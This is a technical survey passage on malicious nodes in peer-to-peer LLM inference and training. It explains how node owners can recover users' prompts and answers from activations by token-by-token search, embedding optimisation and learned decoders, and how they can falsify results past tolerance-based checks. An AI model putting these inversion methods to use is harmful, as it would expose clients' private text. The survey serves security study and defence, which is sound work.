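# Malicious participants in peer-to-peer AI inference and training: data leakage and false results

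## How strangers' computers share one model, and what each can see and change

Peer-to-peer AI means running or training one large model on many computers that belong to different people and exchange data over the internet. Each computer is a node, and an open group of nodes running or training one model together is a swarm. A client is a participant who submits a prompt and receives the answer. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, trace the idea to volunteer projects such as SETI@home and Folding@home, which combined millions of ordinary machines for scientific computing. They add that volunteers had no motive to cheat because those projects paid nothing, whereas a paid node can save money by doing less work than it is paid for.

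People pool their machines mostly because of memory. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learned in training, and they have to reach a graphics card before the card can do anything with them. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, takes up 352 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A cheap card may have 8. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *Petals*, calculated that 44 such cards could hold the model between them, or 22 if each parameter took one byte. Someone with a single card can instead use "offloading", which keeps the weights in ordinary memory and copies them to the card a few layers at a time, but this is slow. With Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model, three networked cards produced about 2.3 tokens per second in tests by Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over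 The Internet*, against 0.14 for offloading. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.)

Because a stranger's machine carries out part of the computation, its owner can read whatever data passes through it and can send on false results.

### One prompt through a chain of nodes

Petals, the system in both of those papers, splits a model by layers. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. In Petals each node holds a stage, which is a block of consecutive layers, and the client assembles a chain of nodes that together cover the whole stack. A prompt then travels as follows:

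1. The client's software cuts the text into tokens and looks up an embedding for each one, a list of numbers from a table that the client keeps on its own machine.
2. The client sends the embeddings to the first node. That node runs its layers and produces a new list of numbers for each token, the activations.
3. The first node passes the activations to the second, which runs its own layers and passes the result on, and so down the chain.
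4. The last node returns its activations to the client, which turns them into a probability for every possible next token and picks one.
5. The client looks up the embedding of the new token and sends it into the chain. The cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

A 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers can be split across four nodes, each holding 20 layers, or roughly 17.5 billion parameters. Each node's share takes up 35 GB at two bytes per parameter, or about 9 GB if the node compresses it to four bits. The activations for one token are 8,192 two-byte numbers, or about 16 KB per hop. Going from the client through all four nodes and back takes five hops, so each new token generates about 80 KB of traffic. A 1,000-token prompt sends about 16 MB over each hop, once, at the start. Petals halves this traffic by compressing the activations before sending them.

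A home connection can easily send the 16 kilobytes of activations for each token, which is far more data than is needed to identify the token. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so 15 bits are enough to identify any of them. The activations also carry information about the surrounding text, but they have ample room for the token's identity, which is why a node can often recover the prompt from them.

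Each node also stores the attention "keys" and "values" computed from earlier tokens for as long as the session lasts, because its layers need them to process each new token. The client keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage. If a node disconnects, the client finds another with the same layers and sends it the whole history. This lets generation continue despite unreliable volunteers, but each failure exposes the full session to one more stranger.

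In the faster version of the protocol, a node sends its output to the next node and to the client at the same time. The two recipients can compare checksums, short codes computed from the data, to confirm that they got the same numbers, but a match is no evidence that the node ran the right layers.

This openness is part of what attracts researchers. Yandex Research's *Petals* (2023) points out that the inputs and outputs of every block cross the network, so a client can insert its own small trainable modules between the layers. The nodes help train these modules by sending training signals back along the chain, but they never change their own weights. A bad node can therefore spoil one client's fine-tuning without altering the model for anyone else.

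Other networks give each node a full copy of the model. In the market Lin and Zhang propose, a node takes a whole job, and its owner can read the prompt as plain text. *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network* (Nair and Saini, 2026) describes another such network, in which a node forwards each request to the peer that has recently processed the most similar opening text. To make this possible, every node regularly broadcasts an index of the text openings in its memory, so parts of a user's prompt may reach nodes that never served the request. Nair and Saini explicitly set privacy aside and assume that nodes may crash but never cheat.

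### How a swarm trains a model

Training runs the same chain in both directions. After the forward pass, the last stage compares the model's prediction with the correct text and computes the loss, a number that measures the error. The nodes then work backwards through the chain to compute how each weight contributed to the loss. Splitting this work by layers is called pipeline parallelism.

Write *h*ₛ for the activations that leave stage *s*, θₛ for that stage's weights, *f*ₛ for the function its layers compute and *L* for the loss. On the way forward, the node computes *h*ₛ = *f*ₛ(*h*ₛ₋₁, θₛ). On the way back it receives ∂*L*/∂*h*ₛ, the activation gradient, from the stage after it, and computes two things:

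- the weight gradient, ∂*L*/∂θₛ = (∂*L*/∂*h*ₛ)(∂*f*ₛ/∂θₛ), which it uses to update its own layers;
- the activation gradient for the previous stage, ∂*L*/∂*h*ₛ₋₁ = (∂*L*/∂*h*ₛ)(∂*f*ₛ/∂*h*ₛ₋₁), which it sends back.

A node uses the gradient it receives to compute both the update to its own weights and the gradient it sends to the previous stage. If the incoming gradient is false, the node updates its weights wrongly and the error spreads to every earlier stage. False activations first distort the later stages and the loss, and the distorted loss then corrupts every gradient sent back.

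Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, use what they call the square-cube law to explain why this works over ordinary internet connections. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes on the order of *n*³ operations, but the result contains only *n*² numbers to send. If the layers become twice as wide, a node has eight times as much to compute but only four times as much to send, so the connection limits speed less as the model grows. They trained a language model on low-power cards with connections below 200 megabits per second. It had a billion parameters, many of them reused across layers, and would have had about 13 billion without the reuse.

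Data parallelism divides the training examples among the nodes instead of the model's layers. Every node has a full copy of the model and computes a weight gradient on its own share of the data. The nodes then average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy. The drawback is that the whole model must fit on each node.

SWARM, built by Ryabinin and colleagues, combines the two. Several nodes hold identical copies of each stage. Small routing programs called trainers send every batch of examples through the stages, choosing one node at each stage and giving faster nodes more work. If a node fails to respond, the trainer stops using it for a few minutes and sends the batch to another node in the same stage. Once the nodes in a stage have collected enough gradients, they average them and update their shared layers. Nodes can also move to a stage that is short of capacity, where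 they copy the current weights from the nodes already there. An honest node therefore depends on a constantly changing set of strangers. According to *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), such frameworks exchange activations and their gradients without verification.

Nodes can train a model together by reinforcement learning without exchanging gradients. In reinforcement learning, a model writes completions, which are attempted answers to set problems, and learns from the ones that score well. Nodes with full copies of the model can write completions separately, share only the text and perhaps a score, and compute their updates locally. Text takes little bandwidth to send, and anyone can read it. But a node that learns from other nodes' completions also learns from any that a hostile participant writes.

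The table sets out who handles each signal.

| Signal | Where it occurs | Who sees it | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Inference and training split by layers | The node that computes them and the next node; also the client in Petals and the trainer in SWARM | The node that computes them; in SWARM, also the trainer that routes them |
| Activation gradients | Training and fine-tuning split by layers | The later node that computes them and the earlier node that receives them; also the client in Petals and the trainer in SWARM | The later node; in SWARM, also the trainer |
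| Weight gradients | Data parallelism, including the averaging within a SWARM stage | The node that computes them and the nodes that average them | The node that computes them, and any node that does part of the averaging |
| Completions | Inference on full copies; reinforcement learning by shared text | The node that writes them, and the client or every node that trains on them | The node that writes them |

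### Attackers, and how exposure grows with the chain

A curious node ("honest-but-curious" in the security literature) does its work correctly, but its owner tries to learn private data from what it receives. Because its outputs are correct, checking them cannot reveal it, and defences against false results do not protect privacy. A malicious node ("Byzantine" in the literature) may return anything. Its owner may want to influence other people's answers or collect a reward without doing the computation. A node with broken hardware can look much the same from outside.

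Colluding nodes share information and coordinate the results they return. Collusion matters most for defences that compare results, because if a client runs a prompt through two separate chains, colluders in both can return the same wrong numbers. Sybil identities are apparently separate participants controlled by one party. They are easy to create where joining is free. In Lin and Zhang's market, anyone can generate a new identity, and a cheat who loses one can rejoin under another, but without the accumulated earnings that the market holds as collateral.

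If the model is open, attackers have all of its weights, including the embedding table and the layers on other nodes. They can run the model on their own computers with any text and compare the results with what passes through their node. They don't know the client's input or the random choices that the client or a verifier keeps secret.

Researchers defend against different kinds of attacker, so their results are hard to compare without knowing what each study assumes. Dolatabadi and colleagues, for example, assume that fewer than half of the nodes at any stage are malicious and that honest parties run the first and last layers. They also assume at first that attackers do not collude, and later relax that condition. The assumption about the first and last layers is reasonable for an organised training run, where those layers handle the data and compute the loss, but it does not hold for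 a public Petals swarm, where a stranger may serve the first layers.

Longer chains meet more attackers. Suppose that a share *m* of nodes is malicious and that a client picks *k* nodes independently at random. The chance that at least one of them is malicious is 1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ. With *m* at 5%:

- a chain of 4 nodes includes a malicious one in 19% of requests;
- a chain of 8, in 34%;
- a chain of 22, the number for BLOOM at one byte per parameter, in 68%;
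- a chain of 44, in 90%.

Compressing a model so that it fits on fewer nodes is therefore a security measure as well as a way to save time.

These figures are only a guide, because clients do not pick nodes at random. A Petals client looks for the fastest route, so the risk depends on the attacker's share of traffic rather than of machines, and an attacker with good hardware and a nearby connection will get more than 5% of the traffic. A malicious node anywhere in the chain can falsify the answer, but the first node can see the prompt far more easily than the others, and the chance that the first node is malicious remains 5% however long the chain is. A client who opens 20 sessions, with a freshly chosen first node each time, has a 64% chance of getting a malicious first node at least once.

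Exposure is worse in SWARM because the routing changes from batch to batch. With eight stages and 5% malicious nodes, about a third of batches would reach at least one attacker during the forward pass. Since the nodes in each stage average their gradients, the errors would enter the shared weights in almost every update.

### What open networks tell their users

Borzunov and colleagues, who developed Petals, wrote in 2022 that nodes serving the first layers can recover the input tokens. They advised people with sensitive data to use only trusted nodes or set up their own swarm. On the package page for Petals 1.0.0, the developers also warned that "it is technically possible for peers serving model layers to recover input data" and the model's outputs, or to modify them maliciously. They asked users to keep sensitive data off the public swarm.

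As of late 2026, the official Petals page has a milder notice. It tells users that other people in the public swarm will help process their data, and again recommends a private swarm for anything sensitive. It also says that serving layers does not let others run custom code on the host's computer. The page offers Llama 2, Falcon and BLOOM, which date from 2022 and 2023. It still invites people to connect a graphics card, but that is weak evidence of how many nodes are online.

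Lin and Zhang describe BeeNet, a newer network, as a live early instance of their market. At its published prices, a card's owner would earn 5.6 US cents per million output tokens. They estimate that electricity for a typical card costs 7.8 cents per million tokens when it handles one request at a time, and 1.9 cents when it batches enough requests to reach 400 tokens per second. An honest owner with too few requests would lose money, and an obvious way to save some would be to run a smaller model than the client paid for. Initially, the market's rules send outside nodes only jobs whose requesters have explicitly agreed to let strangers read them.

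Dolatabadi and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research used SWARM to train a model on 128 machines in different places. This was an experiment in detecting attacks, not a standing network that anyone could join.

### Why honest machines disagree

Repeating a node's computation and comparing the results is the obvious way to catch a malicious node, but two honest machines may also get different results. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of the steps affects the result.

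Two machines can both follow the rules and still get different totals if they add the same numbers in a different order. For example, a common two-byte format can represent only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. If one machine adds 2,048, 1 and 1 from left to right, the first sum, 2,049, rounds down to 2,048. The same thing happens with the second 1, so the total is 2,048. If the other machine adds the two 1s first, it gets 2,048 + 2 = 2,050.

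A layer of a large model adds up thousands of products for each number it produces, and rounding makes the result depend slightly on the order of addition. That order depends on the type of card, the software and how many other requests the card is processing. Cards usually keep their running totals at higher precision, which makes the differences much smaller but does not remove them. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference may change which one the client picks, and two runs of the same prompt then diverge from that token on.

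Honest nodes on different hardware can get slightly different results from the same computation, which rules out the simplest checks. Borzunov and colleagues suggested in 2022 that nodes could publish a cryptographic hash of their inputs and outputs, a short code that changes completely if a single bit changes, so that anyone with the inputs could test the result. On mixed hardware, this test would also flag honest nodes. A verifier, meaning any party that checks whether a node computed what it was asked to, therefore generally needs to accept some numerical difference, called a tolerance. If the tolerance is too small, honest nodes fail the check, but if it is too large, a dishonest node can pass with altered results.

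Completeness is the probability that an honest node passes the check, and soundness is the probability that a dishonest one fails it. A verifier needs both, and even a small shortfall in completeness can be serious. Suppose 50 nodes out of 1,000 are malicious, and a verifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It flags 45 malicious nodes and 9 or 10 honest ones, so about one accusation in six is false. In Lin and Zhang's market, a false accusation is expensive because a confirmed cheat forfeits all pending earnings. They calculate that if honest owners accept losing up to 1% of their income to false flags, and the verifier catches 90% of the cheats it examines, the false-flag rate must stay below about 0.9%. At 1%, no frequency of checks both deters cheating and keeps honest owners in the network.

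Identifying which node caused an error is harder than detecting the error. If a client sends a prompt through two separate chains of four nodes and gets clearly incompatible results, something went wrong at one of the eight nodes, but the final outputs do not reveal which. Checking every stage narrows the search but can also mislead. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that a small corruption at an early stage may grow as later layers process it, and cross the detection threshold only several stages later. The check then flags an honest node that received corrupted input, and if the network bans that node, the attacker remains.

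## Recovering a prompt from the activations a node receives

The owner of the node with the first layers can recover the prompt most easily. In Petals, that node receives the embeddings themselves, and the owner can identify each token by finding its embedding in the model's public table. Later nodes receive activations that no longer match any entry in the table, because every layer mixes in information from the surrounding text. But anyone who has the earlier layers can still check a guess at the prompt by running it through them and comparing the result with the activations the node received. *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) notes that people widely assume that sending activations instead of text protects privacy.

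### Guessing one token at a time

Checking whole prompts this way would be infeasible. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, allows 128,000¹⁰⁰ possible 100-token prompts, a number with 511 digits.

Causal attention makes the problem far smaller. Attention is the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens. In most models that generate text it is causal, meaning that each token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. If *x*ⱼ is the token at position *j*, and *F* stands for all the layers before the attacker's node, the activation at that position is

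*A*ⱼ = *F*ⱼ(*x*₁, …, *x*ⱼ).

The first activation therefore depends on the first token alone. An attacker can run each of the 128,000 candidates through the earlier layers until one produces a match. Once the attacker knows the first token, the only unknown in the second activation is the second token, which the same search can find. Recovering a 100-token prompt takes at most 128,000 × 100 = 12.8 million tests.

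The search takes little computation. If the attacker stores the results for the tokens already found, each test takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter in the earlier layers. With 8 billion parameters in those layers, 12.8 million tests take about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 35 minutes on a card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. The attacker can also run the search later, since a node can record the activations while doing its work honestly.

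Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) reported near-perfect recovery with this method in *Hidden No More* and gave the details in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025). They used a language model to predict likely next tokens and tested those first, which cut the average search from half the vocabulary to about 100 candidates per position. This reduced the time to recover a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes.

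Rounding differences between machines cause problems for the attacker, as they do for a verifier, and both can handle them by allowing a tolerance. Thomas and colleagues accepted a candidate token if its activation was within a set distance of the recorded one. If no candidate came that close, they took the token from the whole vocabulary whose activation was nearest.

The attack was tested on 1,000 passages of web text, each cut to 50 tokens, with two open models: Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. With Gemma, it recovered every prompt exactly at all six depths tested, the deepest being layer 26. With Llama, it recovered every prompt up to layer 16, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. A smaller test with prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results. The rare failures mostly involved line breaks, hyphens or accidentally repeated words. They occurred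 when the search accepted a plausible wrong token before reaching the right one, which would have matched better. Testing the full vocabulary every time would prevent these errors but take more computation.

### Whether two prompts can share an activation

The search works only if very few tokens match at each position. If two tokens matched at every position, a 50-token prompt would leave 2⁵⁰ candidate prompts, or about 10¹⁵. Several parts of a layer discard information, which could in principle let more than one token match. Normalisation, for instance, rescales its input, so two inputs that differ only in scale come out almost identical.

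*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) treats all language models as invertible, but only when the input has to be text, which leaves far fewer possibilities than allowing any list of numbers. Without that restriction, many different inputs lead to nearly the same activations, so working backwards may produce something unrelated to the original.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) gave a proof for the restricted case in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. ("Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs.) They looked only at the activation for the last token of a prompt, and their argument has three steps:

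1. Take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their last activations as a function of the model's weights. If all the model's components are real-analytic, a strong kind of smoothness, then so is this function. It must be either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of weights. Weights chosen at random have no chance of falling in that set, just as a random point on a page has no chance of landing exactly on a given line.
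2. The distance is not zero everywhere, because it is possible to construct weights that keep the two prompts apart. One way is to make the last position attend almost entirely to the first token on which they differ.
3. Training starts from random weights, and no finite number of ordinary training steps can squeeze the possible outcomes into the thin set.

Different prompts therefore have different last activations with probability one. Exceptions require deliberate choices, such as giving two tokens the same embedding.

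The proof treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. An activation of 4,096 two-byte numbers has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. Prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens outnumber these values, so some of them must have the same activation at the last position. This barely protects the client, because a node receives an activation for every position and the node's owner only needs to tell apart the candidates for one token at a time.

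A distance above zero could still be too small to measure, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on six models and found none, even counting any distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision. In a four-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the closest pair was 0.005 apart after the first layer and 3.975 apart after the last. They also proved that token-by-token recovery stays exact despite noise, as long as the error in each activation is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

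Nikolaou and colleagues' version of the search uses gradients to choose which candidate tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, an early, very small model, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without a mistake. It took 28 seconds on average, compared with 65 minutes when it tried tokens in random order. On a four-bit Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, it recovered 50 prompts of 10 tokens, also without a mistake, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position. They conclude that a company storing or transmitting activations is in effect handling the user's words, and that data-protection rules for text should apply to activations too.

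### Solving for the embeddings first

In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead solve for the prompt's embeddings first and then look for tokens. An optimiser fills each position with arbitrary numbers, runs them through the earlier layers, measures how far the result is from the recorded activations, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference.

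On its own, this works badly. Many sets of numbers lead to nearly the right activations, and most of them correspond to no text at all. Qu and colleagues therefore added a constraint. If *A* is the recorded activations, *v* the numbers being adjusted, and *E*(*t*) the embedding of a token *t*, the optimiser looks for the *v* that minimises

‖*F*(*v*) − *A*‖² + λ Σⱼ minₜ ‖*v*ⱼ − *E*(*t*)‖².

The first term is the mismatch in activations. The second, weighted by λ, is the distance from each position's numbers to the nearest real token embedding. Together they favour solutions that match the activations and look like text.

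The idea came from attacks on images. As Qu and colleagues explain, He, Zhang and Lee had the same problem in 2019 when they reconstructed pictures from an image network's activations, because many garbled pictures produce almost the right activations. They addressed this by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, since natural images are mostly smooth.

The second stage turns the numbers into tokens. Qu and colleagues draw up a shortlist for each position, because simply taking the nearest embedding produces wrong words when *v* has small errors. The shortlist combines the tokens whose embeddings are closest to *v* with those that a small language model predicts are likely to follow the text recovered so far. The language model helps with punctuation and words like "of", whose embeddings are easy to confuse with others. The attack then runs every token on the shortlist through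 the earlier layers and keeps the one whose activation best matches the one the node received. Thomas and colleagues used the same test with far more candidates.

The main experiment divided the 80 layers of Llama-65B equally among four participants. The client held the first 20 layers and the attacker held the last 20, so the attack had to work back through 60 layers. Qu and colleagues used 150 prompts from each of three collections: airline reviews from Skytrax, medical records, and summaries of cases at the European Court of Human Rights.

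On the airline reviews, token accuracy (the share of tokens recovered correctly and in the right position) was 88.4%. The best of three older attacks reached 22.8%. Both stages contributed to the result:

| Optimisation | Choice of tokens | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | Nearest embedding | 38.5% |
| With the constraint | Nearest embedding | 54.9% |
| Without the constraint | Matching activations | 65.1% |
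| With the constraint | Matching activations | 88.4% |

Accuracy on the medical and legal texts was above 90%.

Token accuracy can overstate what an attacker learns, because names and numbers matter more than most words. The attack recovered 66% of named entities in full. This is roughly what we would expect if errors fell at random, since a three-token name would then be recovered in full with probability 0.884³, or 69%. In one airline review, the attack recovered the account of the crew and the refreshments almost word for word, but turned flight JP650 into "pp250" and lost a digit of the date. An attacker would have learned the passenger's full opinion, but not who had flown when.

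The gap between 88.4% and the near-perfect results of Thomas and colleagues probably comes more from the shortlist than from the model. If the right token is missing from the shortlist, the attack has to choose a wrong one, which also spoils the comparison at later positions. Qu and colleagues proved that matching against the whole vocabulary would recover the prompt perfectly, but thought it would take too much computation. By the arithmetic used earlier, it looks feasible. Sixty layers of Llama-65B hold about 49 billion parameters and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a full search for a 100-token prompt would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is less than an hour at 10¹⁴ operations per second, though the attacker would need enough memory for the 60 layers. The 88.4% is therefore better read as the result of a fast attack than as the most that can be recovered from the activations.

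### How much protection depth offers

Giving strangers only the later layers did little to protect prompts in Qu and colleagues' tests. With five participants, the share of tokens recovered correctly fell from 93.2% after 16 layers to 87.5% after 64.

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) found that recovery declined more steeply with depth. They too solve for embeddings, but in deep layers the gradients that guide the optimiser can become very large and make it unstable. To prevent this, they represent each embedding as a combination of a few thousand fixed vectors and adjust how much of each to use. They tested 479 short prompts on a 32-layer Llama 2 model. From layer 2, they recovered 53% of the prompts exactly, using a simpler method suited to shallow layers. With the method for deep layers, they recovered 48% from layer 8, 27% from layer 24 and 4%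 from the last layer.

Even an inexact copy can expose most of a prompt. Dong and colleagues recovered a medical question of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of Llama 3 with an F1 score of 86.9 out of 100. F1 measures how far two sets of tokens overlap, so it is not comparable with token accuracy, which also requires each token to be in the right position. Many of the mistakes were near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". Using a larger model did not make the attack less accurate. With the same mental-health questions and settings for both models, F1 was 88.3 for a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters and 78.5 for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, although the larger model took seven times as long to attack.

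The type of model had a surprisingly large effect on recovery. Dong and colleagues recovered none of the longest prompts exactly from Llama 3, but they recovered 64% of the long coding prompts in one collection exactly from Qwen2.5-Coder, a model of similar size. They suspect that an extra term in Qwen's attention layers explains the difference, but they did not test this by training a model without it.

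Depth seems to hinder mainly attacks that work backwards. An optimiser has to trace the effect of each adjustment through every layer, which gets harder with more layers. Thomas and colleagues only ran candidates forwards, which takes more computation with each additional layer but is no less reliable. They still recovered at least 99.7% of prompts at layer 26. *What Does the Server See?*, a 2026 paper on models split between a user's device and a server, also treats reconstruction as matching activations.

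### Attackers who lack the exact weights

Clients sometimes run a customised version of an open model, often made by adding small trainable modules called adapters and leaving the original weights unchanged. Each node receives only the adapters for its own layers. To attack such a model, Qu and colleagues alternate between improving their estimate of the prompt and improving their estimate of the unknown adapters, holding one fixed while they improve the other. Token accuracy was 85.4% on Guanaco-65B, a chatbot made by adding adapters to Llama, and about 90% on two customised models with 30 billion parameters.

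Dong and colleagues had much less success with models whose weights had changed. They attacked a medical version of Llama 3 and its successor, Llama 3.1, using a copy of Llama 3 that they had trained to imitate the target's activations. On the mental-health prompts, F1 was at best 43 for the medical model and 31 for Llama 3.1, compared with 91 under comparable settings when they had the right weights. These results are compatible with those of Qu and colleagues, who could estimate the missing adapters from the recorded activations and tested each token against those activations. Dong and colleagues took the nearest embedding instead, and Llama 3.1 differs from Llama 3 by much more than an adapter. A privately modified model may therefore offer some protection, depending on how extensive the changes are and whether the nodes can work them out.

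An attacker can also recover prompts without the weights of the earlier layers. In a public swarm, a node's owner can also act as a client, send prompts through the chain and record the activations that reach the node. The owner can collect any number of examples this way, each pairing known text with its activations. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) used such examples in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*.

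Their attack relies on the current token having by far the largest influence on an activation, even though the activation depends on all the text so far. Luo and colleagues compared two sentences that were identical except that one had "dog" where the other had "cat". After the first layer, the activations differed sharply at that word and only slightly at the words that followed. When they plotted activations from many texts, those for "the" formed one cluster, those for "which" another, and so on. A small neural network can learn to recover a prompt by sorting each activation into the right cluster.

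They tried three versions of the attacker, on models with fewer than 4 billion parameters:

- An attacker with plenty of text of the same kind as the victim's prompts recovered more than 90% of tokens at every depth. For Phi-3.5, a Microsoft model, building the examples took about 2.4 million tokens of queries, which would have cost between $3 and $6 at the commercial prices of the time.
- An attacker with text of a different kind did worse at first, because the examples lacked many of the victim's words. In one test on GPT-2, accuracy dropped from 98% to 61%. Placing the missing tokens after random stretches of text filled the gap, and accuracy typically rose by about 20 percentage points. This took 73 million tokens of queries for Phi-3.5.
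- An attacker with no text and a budget of one query token per vocabulary entry, about 32,000 for Phi-3.5, recovered 92% of the tokens in Wikipedia articles from the activations entering layer 2. The figure was 40% at layer 18 and 14% after the last layer.

Training the small network may be laborious, but it then processes each activation quickly. A curious node owner could plausibly use it to read every session that passes through the node, whereas a token-by-token search would be practical only for selected sessions. The network also decodes each position separately, so a mistake early in the prompt does not cause errors later.

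Dong and colleagues had a similar idea but trained a translation model to turn activations into whole sentences. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, it achieved an F1 of 91 on mental-health questions but only 60 on programming problems. The training examples covered general topics and were more like the health questions. The translations read well but sometimes left out entire sentences.

### Looking for one fact, or for a picture

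Many attackers would be satisfied with a single detail, such as a diagnosis or a location. Lyu and colleagues tested an attack that looks for such details, using the same three kinds of text. It compares each attribute in a list of candidates with the activations, a few neighbouring positions at a time, because a single word may occupy several tokens. It needs no activations labelled with the right attribute. In the best cases it ranked the correct candidate first 99.7% of the time for medical records, 98.0% for airline reviews and 98.6% for court cases. The experiment tested a claim by Qu and colleagues, who had doubted that looking for attributes was a practical threat, since a long prompt may mention several places or people and the result would be confusing.

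These figures measure an easier task than recovering a prompt, and its difficulty depends on the length of the candidate list. Picking one of five cities is much easier than picking one of five thousand. Finding an attribute in a text also doesn't establish whom it describes, but it may be enough for an attacker who already knows the client and wants to confirm a suspicion.

A small part of a node's data can be enough to reveal private details from a prompt. Some newer models replace much of their attention with a recurrent state, a running summary of fixed size that the model updates with each token. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports an experiment on one such model, Granite, in which the attacker saw only 8,192 numbers, or 0.149% of the state. From these, the attacker identified a person's private condition in 69% of cases in one run and 83% in another,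 compared with 25% for guessing. The attacker could also tell every time which of several response rules the model had been told to follow. None of the people had appeared in the attacker's training examples.

Unlike text tokens, pixels can take a continuous range of values, so an attacker recovering an image has no vocabulary to work through and no way to confirm one small piece at a time. The attacker gets an approximation, judged by how much it resembles the original. Nikolaou and colleagues left open whether their proof extends to models that process images or music. This may matter little in practice, because a slightly blurred face can identify someone just as well as a sharp one.

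### Answers leak as well

The client sends each new token of the answer back through the same chain of nodes as the prompt. Every node therefore receives an activation for each token of the answer except the last, which the client has no reason to send.

The tokens the model generates are easier to recover than the prompt. An attacker who already has the prompt can run the same open model on it and see which token is most likely to come next. If the client always takes the most probable token, this guess will nearly always be correct.

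The last node's owner does not need to search. The client uses the output layer to turn that node's activations into probabilities for the next token, and if the model is open, this layer is public, so the owner can apply it too. When the client chooses at random among the likely tokens, the owner sees the probabilities immediately and learns which token was chosen one step later, when that token passes through the model. In Qu and colleagues' set-up, the last participant already holds the output layer.

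A node in the middle of the chain can get a rough preview of the model's predictions by applying the output layer to its own activations. Researchers have long used this technique to study how models arrive at a prediction, according to *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models* (2024). The node can get a more accurate result by downloading the remaining layers and finishing the computation privately. This works from any point in the chain because the node has activations for every position.

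The keys and values that nodes store during a session are another source. Nikolaou and colleagues mention leaked keys and values as a natural setting for their search. A node's owner who did not record the activations as they arrived may therefore still be able to recover the text later.

### What each attacker needs, and how far the tests reach

The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker needs besides the activations. For a public swarm running an unmodified open model, the first row applies.

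| Attack | What the attacker must have | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues; Nikolaou and colleagues | The weights of all earlier layers | The exact prompt, or very nearly |
| Qu and colleagues | The original model's weights; the attack can estimate other nodes' adapters | Most tokens in the right position, and about two thirds of names |
| Dong and colleagues, by optimisation | The weights of all earlier layers; a related model works much less well | Most tokens, even in long prompts |
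| Dong and colleagues, by translation | Activations for known texts on similar topics | A readable version, perhaps with sentences missing |
| Luo and colleagues | Activations for known texts, from about 32,000 tokens to 73 million | Nearly all tokens with many queries; far fewer in deep layers with few |
| Lyu and colleagues | A list of candidate attributes | The candidate that fits best |

The experiments were run under more controlled conditions than a public swarm. Qu and colleagues describe theirs as purely simulated, and Luo and colleagues ran Petals on their own server. In a real swarm, the client's software may compress the activations, and the hardware on the other nodes varies. Neither is likely to protect the prompt much, because Qu and colleagues still recovered most tokens after rounding activations to eight bits, and Thomas and colleagues allowed for differences between machines.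 Qu and colleagues notified the developers of Petals and of LocalAI, another project that can spread a model over several computers, 60 days before they published.

Prompt length is a more serious gap. The exact recoveries mostly involved prompts of 10 to 50 tokens, but a client may send a document of many thousands. The number of tests grows only in proportion to length, but each test also takes longer as more text precedes it, and one wrong token can disrupt the recovery of everything after it. Dong and colleagues' result for 4,112 tokens suggests that long prompts are still exposed, though perhaps not word for word.

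The models used to test full prompt recovery are also old, dating from 2018 to 2024, and the attacks that achieved exact or near-exact recovery used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Many recent open models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. The token-by-token search should still work on them, since they also use causal attention and have public weights. But when two blocks are almost equally suitable for a token, a rounding difference could send the token to a different block on the attacker's machine, and the right candidate would then fail to match.

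## Recovering training data from activations and gradients

A node can steal training data only if someone meant to keep that data from it. Many open training runs use public text, and the organisers send each node the passages it should process. The attacks below matter in two other cases. In the first, a data owner such as a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own records but runs some of the layers on strangers' computers, which receive activations and activation gradients. In the second, called federated learning, several organisations each train a full copy of the model on their own records and share only weight gradients.

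### What training changes for a node in the middle

*Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the data owner runs the first and last stages, which both handle the text, so outsiders hold only the stages in between. An attacker there has a harder job than during inference, because the token-by-token search for prompts requires the weights of all earlier layers. In training, those weights change at every step, and a node may know only its own. In SWARM, nodes copy the current weights of any stage they join, so an attacker with several nodes could get around this by collecting a fairly recent copy of the whole model.

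For an attacker without the current weights, the public model that the fine-tuning started from may be close enough to use instead. Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, compared the activations for the same text before and after fine-tuning. Their cosine similarity, which is 100% when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was close to 100% in the early layers and stayed above 50% in the later ones.

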